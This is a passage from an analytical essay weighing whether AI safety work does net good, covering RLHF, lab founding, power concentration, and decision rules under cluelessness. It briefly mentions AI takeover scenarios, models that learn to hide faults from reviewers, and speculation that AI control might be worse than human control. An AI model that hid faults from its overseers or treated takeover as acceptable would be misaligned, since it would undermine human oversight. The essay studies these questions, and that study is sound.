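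These facts make it very likely that some AI safety research and some AI laws would have existed anyway, but they don't explain the form the rules took. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within a few months. Williams and Freund write that such policies then served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York, and Illinois modelled much of its own law on those two. State legislatures passed well over a hundred AI laws in a single year, but by July 2026 only three states had comprehensive laws on the most advanced models. If public anxiety about AI were enough to produce such laws, more states would probably have had them.

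The resemblance doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published nothing. OpenAI might have written the first policy in 2024, and California might have copied that one. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it is judging its own influence.

Amodei describes one way that influence works. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to give that reason to the companies she turned down. He writes, without giving figures, that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of its importance. This would still influence those companies, but the influence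 might disappear once they found out.

The sceptic's claim is least convincing about who is building AI. Amodei says that thinking about the risks led to the founding of Anthropic. Without people who had those worries, one of the leading AI companies might not exist, or might have very different leaders. If Anthropic's models help to run a permanent institution, this influence on who builds AI could be the movement's most lasting effect, whether good or bad.

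Suppose the sceptic is right that everything else would have happened eventually, and that the movement only brought safety policies forward by three years. If the chance of lock-in is 5 per cent a year, the chance that it comes during those three years, when the policies would otherwise have been missing, is 14 per cent. If it comes later, the earlier start matters only because of what companies learned or prevented in the meantime.

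Effects that last are often redundant, meaning they would have happened anyway. Companies kept reinforcement learning from human feedback because it made chatbots more useful, and somebody would probably have developed it anyway for the same reason. The promise to pause was less likely to be redundant, because hardly any company would make one for the sake of profit, but it lasted only 29 months. The researcher needs a practice that companies wouldn't have started unprompted but can easily keep up once their staff are used to it. Her standard may meet both conditions for small faults and near-misses, but Illinois will require reports of the gravest incidents with or without it.

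## Whether the indirect effects of AI safety work are good or bad on balance

An effect that lasts until lock-in could still be harmful. Most actions do some good and some harm, and the two rarely fade at the same speed, so an action can be good on balance for ten years but bad in the long run.

### When the harm outlasts the good

Suppose the incident-reporting standard does 10 units of good by preventing accidents and 4 units of harm by favouring large firms, which can easily spare the staff to write reports. Its net effect in the near term is +6. Each effect also has a persistence weight, which is the share of it that would last until lock-in and then become permanent. If both weights are 0.2, the long-run effect is 2 − 0.8, or +1.2. Any other positive weight shared by both effects would change the size of the total but not its sign.

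But if the weight is 0.2 for accident prevention and 0.8 for the advantage to large firms, the long-run effect is

10 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.2.

The benefit starts out two and a half times as large as the harm, so the sign reverses once the harm is more than two and a half times as persistent as the benefit. In that case, the standard does net harm if a long-run unit counts for more than five near-term units.

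The weights depend on how long lock-in takes. If whatever has survived until lock-in becomes permanent, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 after 25 years correspond to constant hazard rates of about 6.4 and 0.9 per cent a year. The table applies those rates to other lengths of time before lock-in.

| Years until lock-in | Good that remains | Harm that remains | Net long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.8 | +3.4 |
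| 10 | 5.3 | 3.7 | +1.6 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 2.6 | −2.2 |

The sign changes after about sixteen and a half years. A study comparing laboratories with and without the standard would find +6 and would not show this change. Anyone who uses such a study to predict the long-run sign is assuming that the good and the harm persist equally.

How long an effect persists depends partly on who wants to keep it. Vietnam rebuilt its bombed districts because people there wanted the damage gone. A harm that somebody profits from is harder to remove. For example, a large firm might lobby to keep a rule that burdens its smaller rivals. Benefits can have defenders too, such as insurers who demand incident reports, so harms won't always outlast benefits.

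### RLHF and faster AI development

Safety research can make AI more useful, which attracts investment and brings advanced AI sooner. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF but denied that all RLHF research is automatically beneficial.

A critic in the comments on Christiano's post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which the critic thought was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on well-written dialogues, without RLHF, would have had a similar effect. He also thought the team that built ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without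 him. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had warned him that it would help companies sell AI.

The evidence on how much RLHF improved the product is weak. OpenAI released one model trained on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and then a successor trained with full RLHF. Commenters disagreed about how much better the successor was, and its other training data may also have changed. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable", but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

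They disagreed less about the numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending because more of it went directly towards AGI. That would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. All these figures are guesses, and only part of the acceleration would be due to RLHF.

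Another objection was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did net harm. He rejected both claims, arguing that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it later, and that a harmful side effect doesn't show the work was harmful overall unless it is weighed against the benefits.

Christiano has also pointed out that safety researchers are a small part of the effort to advance AI and a much larger part of the effort to make it safe. Suppose they do 1 per cent of the work that advances AI and 30 per cent of the work on safety. If they all stopped for fear of speeding AI up, AI would advance almost as fast, but safety work would fall by 30 per cent. This argument is weaker if safety researchers are unusually good at foreseeing which methods will succeed, since they could then be responsible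 for much more than 1 per cent of the progress.

### Whether an earlier arrival is a lasting change

If AGI comes four weeks early, everything that follows might come four weeks early too, for as long as civilisation lasts. Toby Ord calls this an advancement. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws a curve showing how well humanity is doing at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and an advancement moves the curve to the left.

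Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* explains that whether advancing progress is good depends on what ends civilisation. Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year and will eventually produce 100. If something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, ends civilisation on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year removes one year worth 1 unit and adds one worth 100, a gain of 99. But progress might itself cause the end. Ord's example is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year then also brings extinction forward by a year, for a loss of 1 unit.

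Ord thinks the usual argument for faster progress fails because people know too little about which case applies. He suggests either finding out more or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Safety researchers hope to do the second, but their critics fear that they are accidentally advancing all kinds of progress together.

The advancement is worth very little compared with the risks. If humanity has a million good years ahead, four extra weeks at the end would add about one part in 13 million. Suppose each additional year of preparation would lower the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points. Losing four weeks would then raise that chance by about 0.15 percentage points, or one in 650. If a takeover destroyed all the value of the future, the added risk would matter 20,000 times as much as the advancement.

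A four-week speedup in 2022 may also have shrunk by the time AGI arrives. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that somebody could later apply all at once, so progress would have been slower for a while and then faster. A commenter replied that the delay would still have been useful if people had decided not to rush afterwards.

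### The founding of the AI companies

The safety movement may have affected the speed of AI most by helping to start AI companies that compete with one another. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped establish. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety then founded Anthropic.

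Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends the idea of a safety-minded AI company in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 80,000 Hours interview. He works at Anthropic and has family ties to it, so he isn't a neutral judge. In his view, such a company can take a promising safety measure, find the many ways it fails, and make it cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also publish what it learns about how AI systems behave, which helps even if no competitor changes anything.

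Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, worried that the least careful company might determine the outcome. He agreed that Anthropic would probably make little difference if nobody copied it. But Karnofsky expects that if AI systems with reasonable safeguards control most of the world's resources, they will usually be able to contain other AI systems, as police contain criminals despite having to obey more rules.

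How much one careful company achieves also depends on which safeguard it adopts. If three of ten equally advanced companies made their models impossible to steal, a thief would steal from one of the other seven, and the world would be hardly any safer. Protecting the same three companies' models from secret sabotage would help more, because the world would then have three trustworthy suppliers where it might have had none.

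As with the reporting standard, the good and the harm may last for different lengths of time. A company puts pressure on its competitors for as long as it exists, but it can abandon a safety policy in a day. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and is still a leading competitor, though its later pause in releases suggests that some of its caution survived. Nobody can say with confidence whether that caution makes up for the extra competition, because without Anthropic the race might have been slower, or it might have been unchanged, with the same people working for OpenAI.

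### False assurance

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if they are likely to overlook it. He assumes that leaders probably won't deploy an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

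Suppose researchers need eight years to solve an illegible problem. If a legible problem delays deployment until year ten, researchers will have solved both by then. If they solve the legible problem in year five, the company deploys then with the illegible problem still open, so the outcome is worse even though the research succeeded. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists hard-to-see problems, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while being careful and people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good.

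A commenter doubted Wei Dai's assumption that leaders would wait when they could understand a problem. In 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits the assumption better, because tests had found faults that the company's leaders could understand. Evidently, only some of the problems that leaders understand make them wait.

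If leaders don't wait for legible problems to be solved before deploying AI, solving those problems doesn't hasten deployment, so Wei Dai's reason for avoiding them disappears. But the case for his main recommendation would also be much weaker. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and this is true only if leaders delay deployment once they understand the problem.

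Wei Dai presents a different reply from Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to gain the skills they need for a less legible one. Some hoped, for example, that RLHF would prepare them to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wei Dai answers that even less legible problems may be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter worries less about leaders' confidence than about the research itself, because solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse. For instance, a model that has learned to please its reviewers may have learned to hide its faults from them.

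The reporting standard could do good or harm. Reports of a familiar fault help engineers remove an obstacle to release, while reports of an unnoticed fault alert people to a new problem. False confidence probably doesn't last long, since one serious accident can end it. It does permanent damage only if somebody takes an irreversible step in the meantime.

### Concentration of power

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, discussed a more durable harm with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Strict rules, even well-intentioned ones, can protect the companies that already lead. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe prefer to have few companies, because two can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a regulator to watch. Toner sees the logic but asks what happens if the plan works and a very small group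 controls an extremely powerful technology. She thinks such groups have usually been bad for everyone else.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours one possible result in which elections continue and voters get richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

Whether someone should accept more concentration in return for more safety depends on how likely they think a takeover is, and Wiblin notes that well-informed people's estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose two people agree that a policy would remove a tenth of the takeover risk and add one percentage point to the risk of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If one of them puts the takeover risk at 50 per cent, they will expect the policy to remove five points of risk and add one, and so to be good on balance.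 If the other puts it at 0.1 per cent, they will expect the policy to add a hundred times as much risk as it removes, and so to be bad on balance.

Toner also gives a reason to think one form of concentration fades quickly. The computing power needed to match a given AI system falls rapidly after someone builds it, so attempts to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands will probably fail within years. But a group could use its lead to take control of an army or a government, and keep that control after others catch up. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, a lead of a few years might be enough. This possibility is the best reason to give the harm in the opening example a higher persistence weight than the good.

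The researcher could change the standard to reduce that harm. With the same weights, the long-run effect is positive if the harm falls below 2.5 units. If exempting small firms halved the harm to 2 units without making accidents more common, the long-run effect would be 2 − 1.6, or +0.4. She could also ask the laboratory to publish its reports. Toner favours transparency, greater technical expertise in government and more research into how AI systems work, because these help people respond whichever danger is greater. Wiblin adds that tools for finding hidden goals in a model could expose both an AI system that plans to seize power and one that secretly obeys a person who plans to.

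Leaving the choice to a future government isn't neutral either. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people who give a government new powers don't know who will hold them later. He thinks most AI policies have close to a 50 per cent chance of doing harm, because they either centralise power or disperse it.

### Political polarisation

Safety work can also make enemies. Karnofsky observes that in global health, nearly everyone agrees that fewer children should die of preventable diseases. But in AI, almost any proposal has an organised group that wants the opposite. A researcher who does excellent work but irritates one influential person may therefore do more harm than good.

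He has heard many stories of this kind, but they don't show how common such cases are. The Senate's nearly unanimous vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws suggests that American politicians weren't divided by party on at least one question about regulation. Most of the laws that companies now object to came after that vote, and opinions could have hardened since.

Polarisation could reverse a campaign's effect over time. Suppose a campaign persuades six legislators to support regulation and turns four against it. Ten years later, three of the six have lost interest, but all four opponents remain because their party has made opposition part of its programme. A net gain of two legislators has become a net loss of one. If supporters instead turned a law into a routine that opponents stopped noticing, the campaign would look better over time. The reporting standard is less exposed to polarisation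 than a public campaign, since few voters will ever form an opinion about office procedures.

Avoiding every dispute would also reduce the pressure on companies to change. Karnofsky himself hopes that employees and journalists will press AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures, and he compares this to campaigns for better treatment of farm animals.

### Human control and AI control

All these comparisons count a lower risk of AI takeover as a benefit. If a takeover would put an AI civilisation in place of a human one, as MacAskill expects in his essay for Forethought, the long-run benefit depends on how the two compare. Let *H* be the expected value of a future under human control, *A* the expected value of one under AI control, and zero the value of an empty universe. Lowering the probability of takeover by Δ is then worth

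Δ × (*H* − *A*).

If *H* is 100 and *A* is 0, each percentage point is worth 1 unit. If *A* is 60, it is worth 0.4. If *A* is 120, preventing takeover does harm.

Someone who claims to have no idea which civilisation would be better might treat *A* and *H* as equal. Preventing takeover would then have almost no long-run value, but preventing human extinction would still keep about a quarter of its value, by MacAskill's estimates of how likely another civilisation is to arise.

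MacAskill suspects that most people think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human-led one. But he sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the distant future. One could object that any two human-led futures are much more alike than either is to an AI-led one. He replies that human-led futures probably vary dramatically in value too.

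We have good reason to expect *A* to be lower than *H*. AI systems that seized power would have had to deceive or overpower people to do it, which is some evidence that they would treat others badly afterwards. But the same reasoning applies to people who seize power, and some safety work makes it easier for them to do so, because a dictator can also use techniques that keep an AI system obedient.

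Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a human who took over the world might be more likely than an AI system to cause suffering deliberately, and that AI systems might have better values than people. In that case, alignment research would have helped to keep a less sophisticated species in charge of the universe for ever. He still worries about AI takeover and doesn't conclude that it would be good, but he thinks nobody should feel confident about how it compares with humans staying in control.

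### AI welfare and animals

The value of *A* also depends on whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. If they don't, a civilisation made up only of AI systems might contain no welfare at all, and a takeover that killed everyone could be as bad as permanent extinction. If they do, such a civilisation might contain a great deal of welfare. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to AI experiences mattering, and thinks an AI civilisation would then be as good as a human one, should set *A* at 30 when *H* is 100.

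AI welfare affects *H* too, because a human-led future would probably contain enormous numbers of AI systems. If they can suffer and people keep them under permanent control, that future might be far worse than it looks. Research that makes control more reliable could make this outcome more stable. AI systems could also learn from being controlled to regard people as opponents, though that depends on whether they react to constraint as people do.

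Animals create a similar difficulty. Industrial farming exists because people have power over animals, so an AI takeover would probably end it. Preventing takeover allows it to continue until people give it up, which they may never do. Preventing takeover would help animals overall only if it benefited wild animals enough to outweigh this harm, and it isn't clear that it would benefit them at all. People might reduce wild animals' suffering, or they might spread it by taking the animals to other planets. A takeover might also destroy most wildlife, and writers on animal ethics disagree about whether that would be good or bad for the animals.

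A decision's effect on animal suffering depends on how many animals it affects and by how much, so it doesn't help to point out that wild animals will far outnumber farmed ones. Ending farming would remove all the suffering it causes, while even a generous human civilisation might relieve only a small part of the suffering in nature. These arguments better support uncertainty about how AI safety affects animals than the conclusion that it is bad for them. Someone who expects digital minds to vastly outnumber animals in the long run could accept all of these arguments and still think that the effect on animals makes little difference to the total.

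### How likely safety work is to do good

Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that some technical safety work had perhaps a 60 per cent chance of helping rather than hurting, when judged twenty to fifty years later. Karnofsky largely agreed over that limited scope. But he put the odds of doing good at "worse than 51/49" when counting effects over billions of years on all the beings who will ever exist, and he expected the odds to move closer to even as people discovered more considerations.

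These odds alone don't determine whether the work is good or bad in expectation, because that also depends on the size of the possible good and harm. A project with a 51 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing 2 units of harm has a negative expected value. If the possible good and harm are the same size, the same odds give a small positive expected value, and a small advantage is worth a lot when the stakes are enormous. Karnofsky recommends AI safety work for this kind of reason, though he doesn't think it is orders of magnitude better than other causes.

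He also thinks that doubling all AI safety work would be more likely to do good than a single project. Suppose every project has a 51 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, and the results are independent. A thousand projects then have about a 73 per cent chance of doing good overall, and ten thousand about 98 per cent.

Funding more projects averages out mistakes such as annoying the wrong official, but not a mistake the projects might all share about which future to prefer. If human control would be worse than AI control, every project that succeeds only in preventing an AI takeover does harm, and funding more of them does more harm.

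Christiano thinks that people who worry about doing harm often get the quantities wrong. For someone making a serious effort to do good, he thinks the risk of achieving nothing is typically much more important than the risk of doing net harm. Changing the world a great deal usually takes a lot of effort, so he doubts that a project's side effects will often be large enough to outweigh its intended effects. He accepts that about half of all well-intentioned actions may make the world worse through unforeseeable accidents, but those accidents cancel in expectation.

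Suppose a project would do 10 units of good if it worked, but has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. That chance reduces its expected value from 10 to 1. If the remaining 10 per cent is split between a 7 per cent chance of 10 units of good and a 3 per cent chance of 10 units of harm, the expected value falls further, to 0.4. On these figures, Christiano is right that the risk of futility reduces the expected value more than the risk of harm does.

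However, a chance of having no effect can't make an expected value negative. Like an equal persistence weight, it shrinks the expected good and harm by the same proportion. Even if the researcher were 99 per cent sure that her standard would make no difference to the long-run future, the sign of its expected value would still depend on the other 1 per cent.

Christiano also makes exceptions. He is more worried about harm when people seek political power or try to defeat other people's plans, and he sympathises with extreme caution in biosecurity, where he thinks it is easier to make things worse than better. He can imagine that his own research might have done harm, for example by discouraging better researchers or giving irresponsible projects a respectable excuse. Being persuasive is also risky, because if he is 80 per cent sure of a conclusion and convinces everyone else, there is a 20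 per cent chance that he has convinced them of something false.

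## How to decide when the sign is unclear

In the earlier calculation, the reporting standard did long-run harm because its advantage to large firms had a persistence weight of 0.8, a number that nobody has measured. Suppose the researcher studies how safety rules have affected competition in other industries, and can conclude only that the weight lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Call it *w*. If the weight on accident prevention is still 0.2, the long-run value of the standard is

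10 × 0.2 − 4*w* = 2 − 4*w*,

which runs from +0.8 to −1.2 and changes sign when *w* is 0.5.

The standard also does 6 units of good in the near term. If one long-run unit matters as much as 100 near-term units, its total value is between +86 and −114 near-term units, and she still has to decide whether to publish it.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves sets three conditions for complex cluelessness in a choice between two options. The chooser has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first option would tend to be substantially better than those of the second, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

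Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But those children may later have children, and parents may plan smaller families when fewer children die. The nets could therefore make the population larger or smaller, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may feel less pressure to provide them.

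The standard fits the same description. Engineers who get used to reporting small faults may keep the habit when they build far more powerful systems, but large firms may use the standard to keep out rivals for decades. Unlike the two dictator stories, these effects don't mirror each other, so the researcher can't assume they cancel.

The boundary between simple and complex cluelessness may not be sharp. A passer-by who sees someone help an old lady across the road may become slightly kinder, and is less likely to become unkind. Even this trivial act therefore has some remote effects that don't cancel neatly, which supports the doubts in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* about Greaves's distinction. The difference between helping the old lady and publishing the standard could be one of degree.

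Greaves points out that people often face choices that meet her three conditions, such as choosing a degree course, deciding whether to have children or considering giving up caffeine. Most of them make a sensible judgement without agonising. She concludes that either donors are wrong to be so troubled by arbitrary choices, or her conditions don't capture what troubles them. One difference is that someone who takes the wrong job will usually find out and can leave, but the researcher will never learn how her standard affected the year 3000.

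### Choosing a single number

On the orthodox Bayesian view, the researcher should assign a precise credence to each possible value of *w* and choose the option with the higher expected value. If she spreads her credence evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, the average weight is 0.55. The long-run value is then −0.2 and the total is −14, so she shouldn't publish.

This answer depends on spreading her credence evenly over the weights, but her evidence gives her no more reason to do that than to spread it evenly over the hazard rates. Over 25 years, weights of 0.3 and 0.8 correspond to hazard rates of about 4.8 and 0.9 per cent a year. If she spreads her credence evenly over those rates, the average weight is about 0.51 and the total is about +2, so she should publish. The same problem arose with the unknown colour of the book.

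Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls the orthodox view the "Naïve Response" because he thinks it understates how uncertain people are. The usual alternative is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Each function makes her beliefs precise in a way that her evidence doesn't rule out. One might give an average weight of 0.3, another 0.55 and another 0.8. She has no credences about how likely each function is to be right, so she can't average them.

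In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) uses evidence from forecasting to defend assigning a single probability rather than a range. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, although he knew almost nothing about politics in most of the 27 countries. No such referendum followed. One success proves little, but he reports that both he and the typical forecaster on the same website do better than chance on questions like this, often after very little research. Someone whose credence ranged from 5 to 60 per cent could have turned down an even bet that there would be no referendum, which on Lewis's estimate had a 90 per cent chance of winning.

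Political forecasters find out within a year or two whether their forecasts were accurate. Mogensen objects that efforts to shape the far future work over periods too long to observe, so people must rely on intuition. Lewis answers that forecasters also make long chains of uncertain inferences, such as guessing from an anonymous press report whether a president will dismiss an adviser, and still do better than chance.

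His argument has force for the persistence weight, which is a prediction about the next 25 years, because Tetlock's forecasters showed some skill that far ahead, at least on subjects that change slowly. It has much less force for a question such as whether an AI civilisation would be better than a human one, because nobody has scored a forecast of that kind.

Lewis still thinks that complex cluelessness is a real problem. He thinks it is distinctive because the credences are fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them. The researcher should therefore start by learning more about *w*. Suppose she could discover its true value before deciding. If her credence is spread evenly over the weights, she has a 43 per cent chance of finding that the standard is worth publishing, and in those cases it would be worth 43 units on average. The discovery is therefore worth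 about 18 units, three times the standard's whole near-term benefit. Lewis thinks that altruists have neglected such research in favour of easier questions that matter less.

Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also does without imprecise credences, but he believes that cluelessness is a problem that orthodox decision theory can't handle.

### Permitting both options

If the researcher keeps the whole set of probability functions, she needs a rule for choosing when they disagree. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Publishing is better if *w* is 0.3, and doing nothing is better if *w* is 0.8, so she may do either.

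Mogensen applies the rule to a donor choosing between bed nets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. On the estimates he cites, the donor could expect to save the lives of one or two young children by spending the same amount on bed nets. But he argues that remote effects make up nearly all of the difference in expected value. A change in extinction risk as small as one part in 10^20 might outweigh everything else. If Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on at least one admissible probability function, the rule permits the donor to choose it.

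He can't prove that a reasonable person's credences must be so spread out, and says his argument relies largely on intuition. He also doesn't insist on the maximality rule. He is inclined to think the usual advice to fund bed nets is correct, but doesn't know how to defend it without understating the uncertainty.

Greaves considers two other rules. The stricter one permits an option only if no alternative does better on *any* function in the set, so it would permit the researcher neither to publish nor to refrain. The other makes it indeterminate whether each option is permissible. Greaves thinks this second rule best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. A donkey between two identical bales of hay can pick one at random without worrying, because it knows they are equally good. The researcher doesn't know that publishing and refraining are equally good, and they probably aren't.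 The second rule may describe her discomfort accurately, but it doesn't help her choose.

Maximality permits too much in other ways. Suppose she could issue a half-strength version of the standard, with half the good, half the harm and 5 units of wasted effort. This version is never the best choice, because the full standard is better if *w* is low and doing nothing is better if *w* is high. Yet neither alternative is better across the whole range of *w*, so maximality permits the half-strength version.

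Mogensen discusses a further problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga raised. A person may permissibly reject two bets in turn, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit. The researcher could do the same if she were offered a second project that cancels whatever long-run advantage large firms gain from the standard but also reduces long-run value by 1.5 units. The second project's value is 4*w* − 1.5, which also runs from negative to positive. Together, the two projects are worth +0.5 in the long run whatever *w* is, but she may turn down both if she considers them one at a time.

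She can avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans. Carrying out both projects beats doing neither on every function in her set, so the rule forbids the plan of rejecting both. She must then stick to her plan when the second decision comes, even though the rule applied to that decision alone would let her decline the second project.

Another rule judges each option by its lowest expected value. Publishing could be worth as little as −114 and doing nothing is worth 0, so she would have to do nothing. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

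Lewis objects that some possibilities usually seem to him more plausible than others, yet under maximality a single function that ranks two options differently from the rest is enough to block a comparison. Evidence may also barely narrow the range of probabilities in the set. If someone starts with every possible view about a coin's bias, her set will still include functions that give almost any probability of heads, however many tosses she sees. Similarly, if the researcher's set includes enough functions that barely change with evidence, decades of studies on competition might never settle whether she should publish.

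In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) respond to the suggestion that the researcher should attach weights to the functions. They think it borders on incoherence to admit that precise credences are arbitrary and then demand precise credences about those credences. This is a fair reply to someone who wants exact weights. But the researcher may be able to judge that a weight of 0.5 is more plausible than one of 0.8 without knowing how much more, and maximality makes no use of that judgement.

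### Setting aside the unclear consequences

Kollin and colleagues want to explain why the donor should choose bed nets even if she is clueless about the far future. They propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences she is clueless about and deciding based on the rest.

In their simplified version of the case, the nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the treat is worth 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, but from 30 to 80 per cent if she chooses the nets. Make-A-Wish is worth 6 units in total, and the nets between −60 and +15. Once she sets future generations aside, she compares 10 units with 1 and chooses the nets.

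For the researcher, setting aside the long run leaves the near-term benefit of +6, so she should publish.

There are two versions of the theory. In the simpler one, we consider each person in turn and leave out anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead us to choose a much worse option. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and also gives 10 units to either Ben or Carol, depending on some unknown fact. The other gives Ann nothing but gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Carol would get nothing under the first. Whatever the unknown fact is, the second option is worth 20 units in total and the first only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Carol, so we leave them both out and choose the first option because it is better for Ann.

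Kollin and colleagues prefer a version based on the largest *groups* of people for whom the comparison is clear. In this example, the comparison is clear for Ann, Ben and Carol together, so nobody is left out and the second option ranks higher. Where several such groups exist, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

The answer can therefore depend on how the researcher divides up the consequences. The long-run benefit of the standard is worth 200 near-term units, and the long-run harm is between 120 and 320. If she treats everyone in the long run as a single block, the comparison for them is unclear, and the 6 near-term units decide the matter. But the people the standard protects from accidents may not be the same people who suffer under powerful firms. If she counts them separately, publishing is clearly good for the first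 group and clearly bad for the second.

| People she counts | Value of publishing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Near term only | +6 | Publish |
| Near term, and those protected later | +206 | Publish |
| Near term, and those harmed later | −114 to −314 | Don't publish |
| Everyone | +86 to −114 | Unclear |

The second and third rows are the largest groups with a clear answer, but their answers conflict, so bracketing gives her no guidance. She gets the verdict of +6 only by grouping everyone in the long run together.

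Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time rather than into people, partly because present actions affect who will be born. The people protected and the people harmed could then fall in the same region if they live in the same place at the same time. But the benefits and harms still fall on people, and it is hard to see why the region they live in should affect what the researcher ought to do.

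The philosopher Brian Hedden raises another objection. A small extra benefit breaks an exact tie between two options, but it doesn't settle an unclear comparison. If the long-run value of publishing could be anywhere from −120 to +80 near-term units, adding 6 leaves it just as unclear. Kollin and colleagues reply that this objection assumes its conclusion, because on their theory unclear consequences provide no reason for or against an option. They accept that they still have to justify the theory, and do so mainly by arguing that it gives sensible answers in cases like the donor's. Someone who doesn't share their intuition about the donor has little other reason to accept the theory.

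Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle. Suppose one person is 1 unit better off under *A* than under *B*, and 1 unit better off under *B* than under *C*, while the effects on a second person are unclear in both comparisons. But the second person is at least 8 units better off under *C* than under *A*, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2. Bracketing then ranks *A* above *B*, *B* above *C*, and *C* above *A*. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time might keep trading until she had given something up for nothing. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her compare whole plans, as the researcher could with her two projects.

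They conclude that bracketing favours work on near-term problems over work on the far future. One reader objected that this needn't count against AI safety, because many people who work on it expect AI to threaten people alive today, including the families who receive bed nets. A defender of bracketing replied that this argument also needs support for the claims that a particular project lowers the risk and that it helps present people more than the best alternative. The researcher is fairly well placed to support the first claim, since she can measure whether her standard prevents accidents.

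### Changing the action

She might do better to change the standard than to keep looking for the right rule. Suppose she exempts small firms and gives the others free software that fills in most of each report, and this cuts the harm from 4 units to 1. The long-run value becomes 2 − *w*, which is between +1.2 and +1.7, and the near-term value rises to +9.

For every weight in the range, the redesigned standard is better than both the original and doing nothing, so rules that led to different choices about the original now all lead to choosing the redesign.

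| Rule | If she can publish the original or do nothing | If she can also publish the redesigned standard |
|---|---|---|
| Precise credence, average weight 0.55 | Do nothing | Publish the redesigned standard |
| Maximality | Either | Publish the redesigned standard |
| Highest minimum value | Do nothing | Publish the redesigned standard |
| Bracketing, with the long run as one block | Publish the original | Publish the redesigned standard |

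Even if the exemptions and the software made the standard less effective, its long-run value would stay positive as long as it still did more than 4 of the original 10 units of good.

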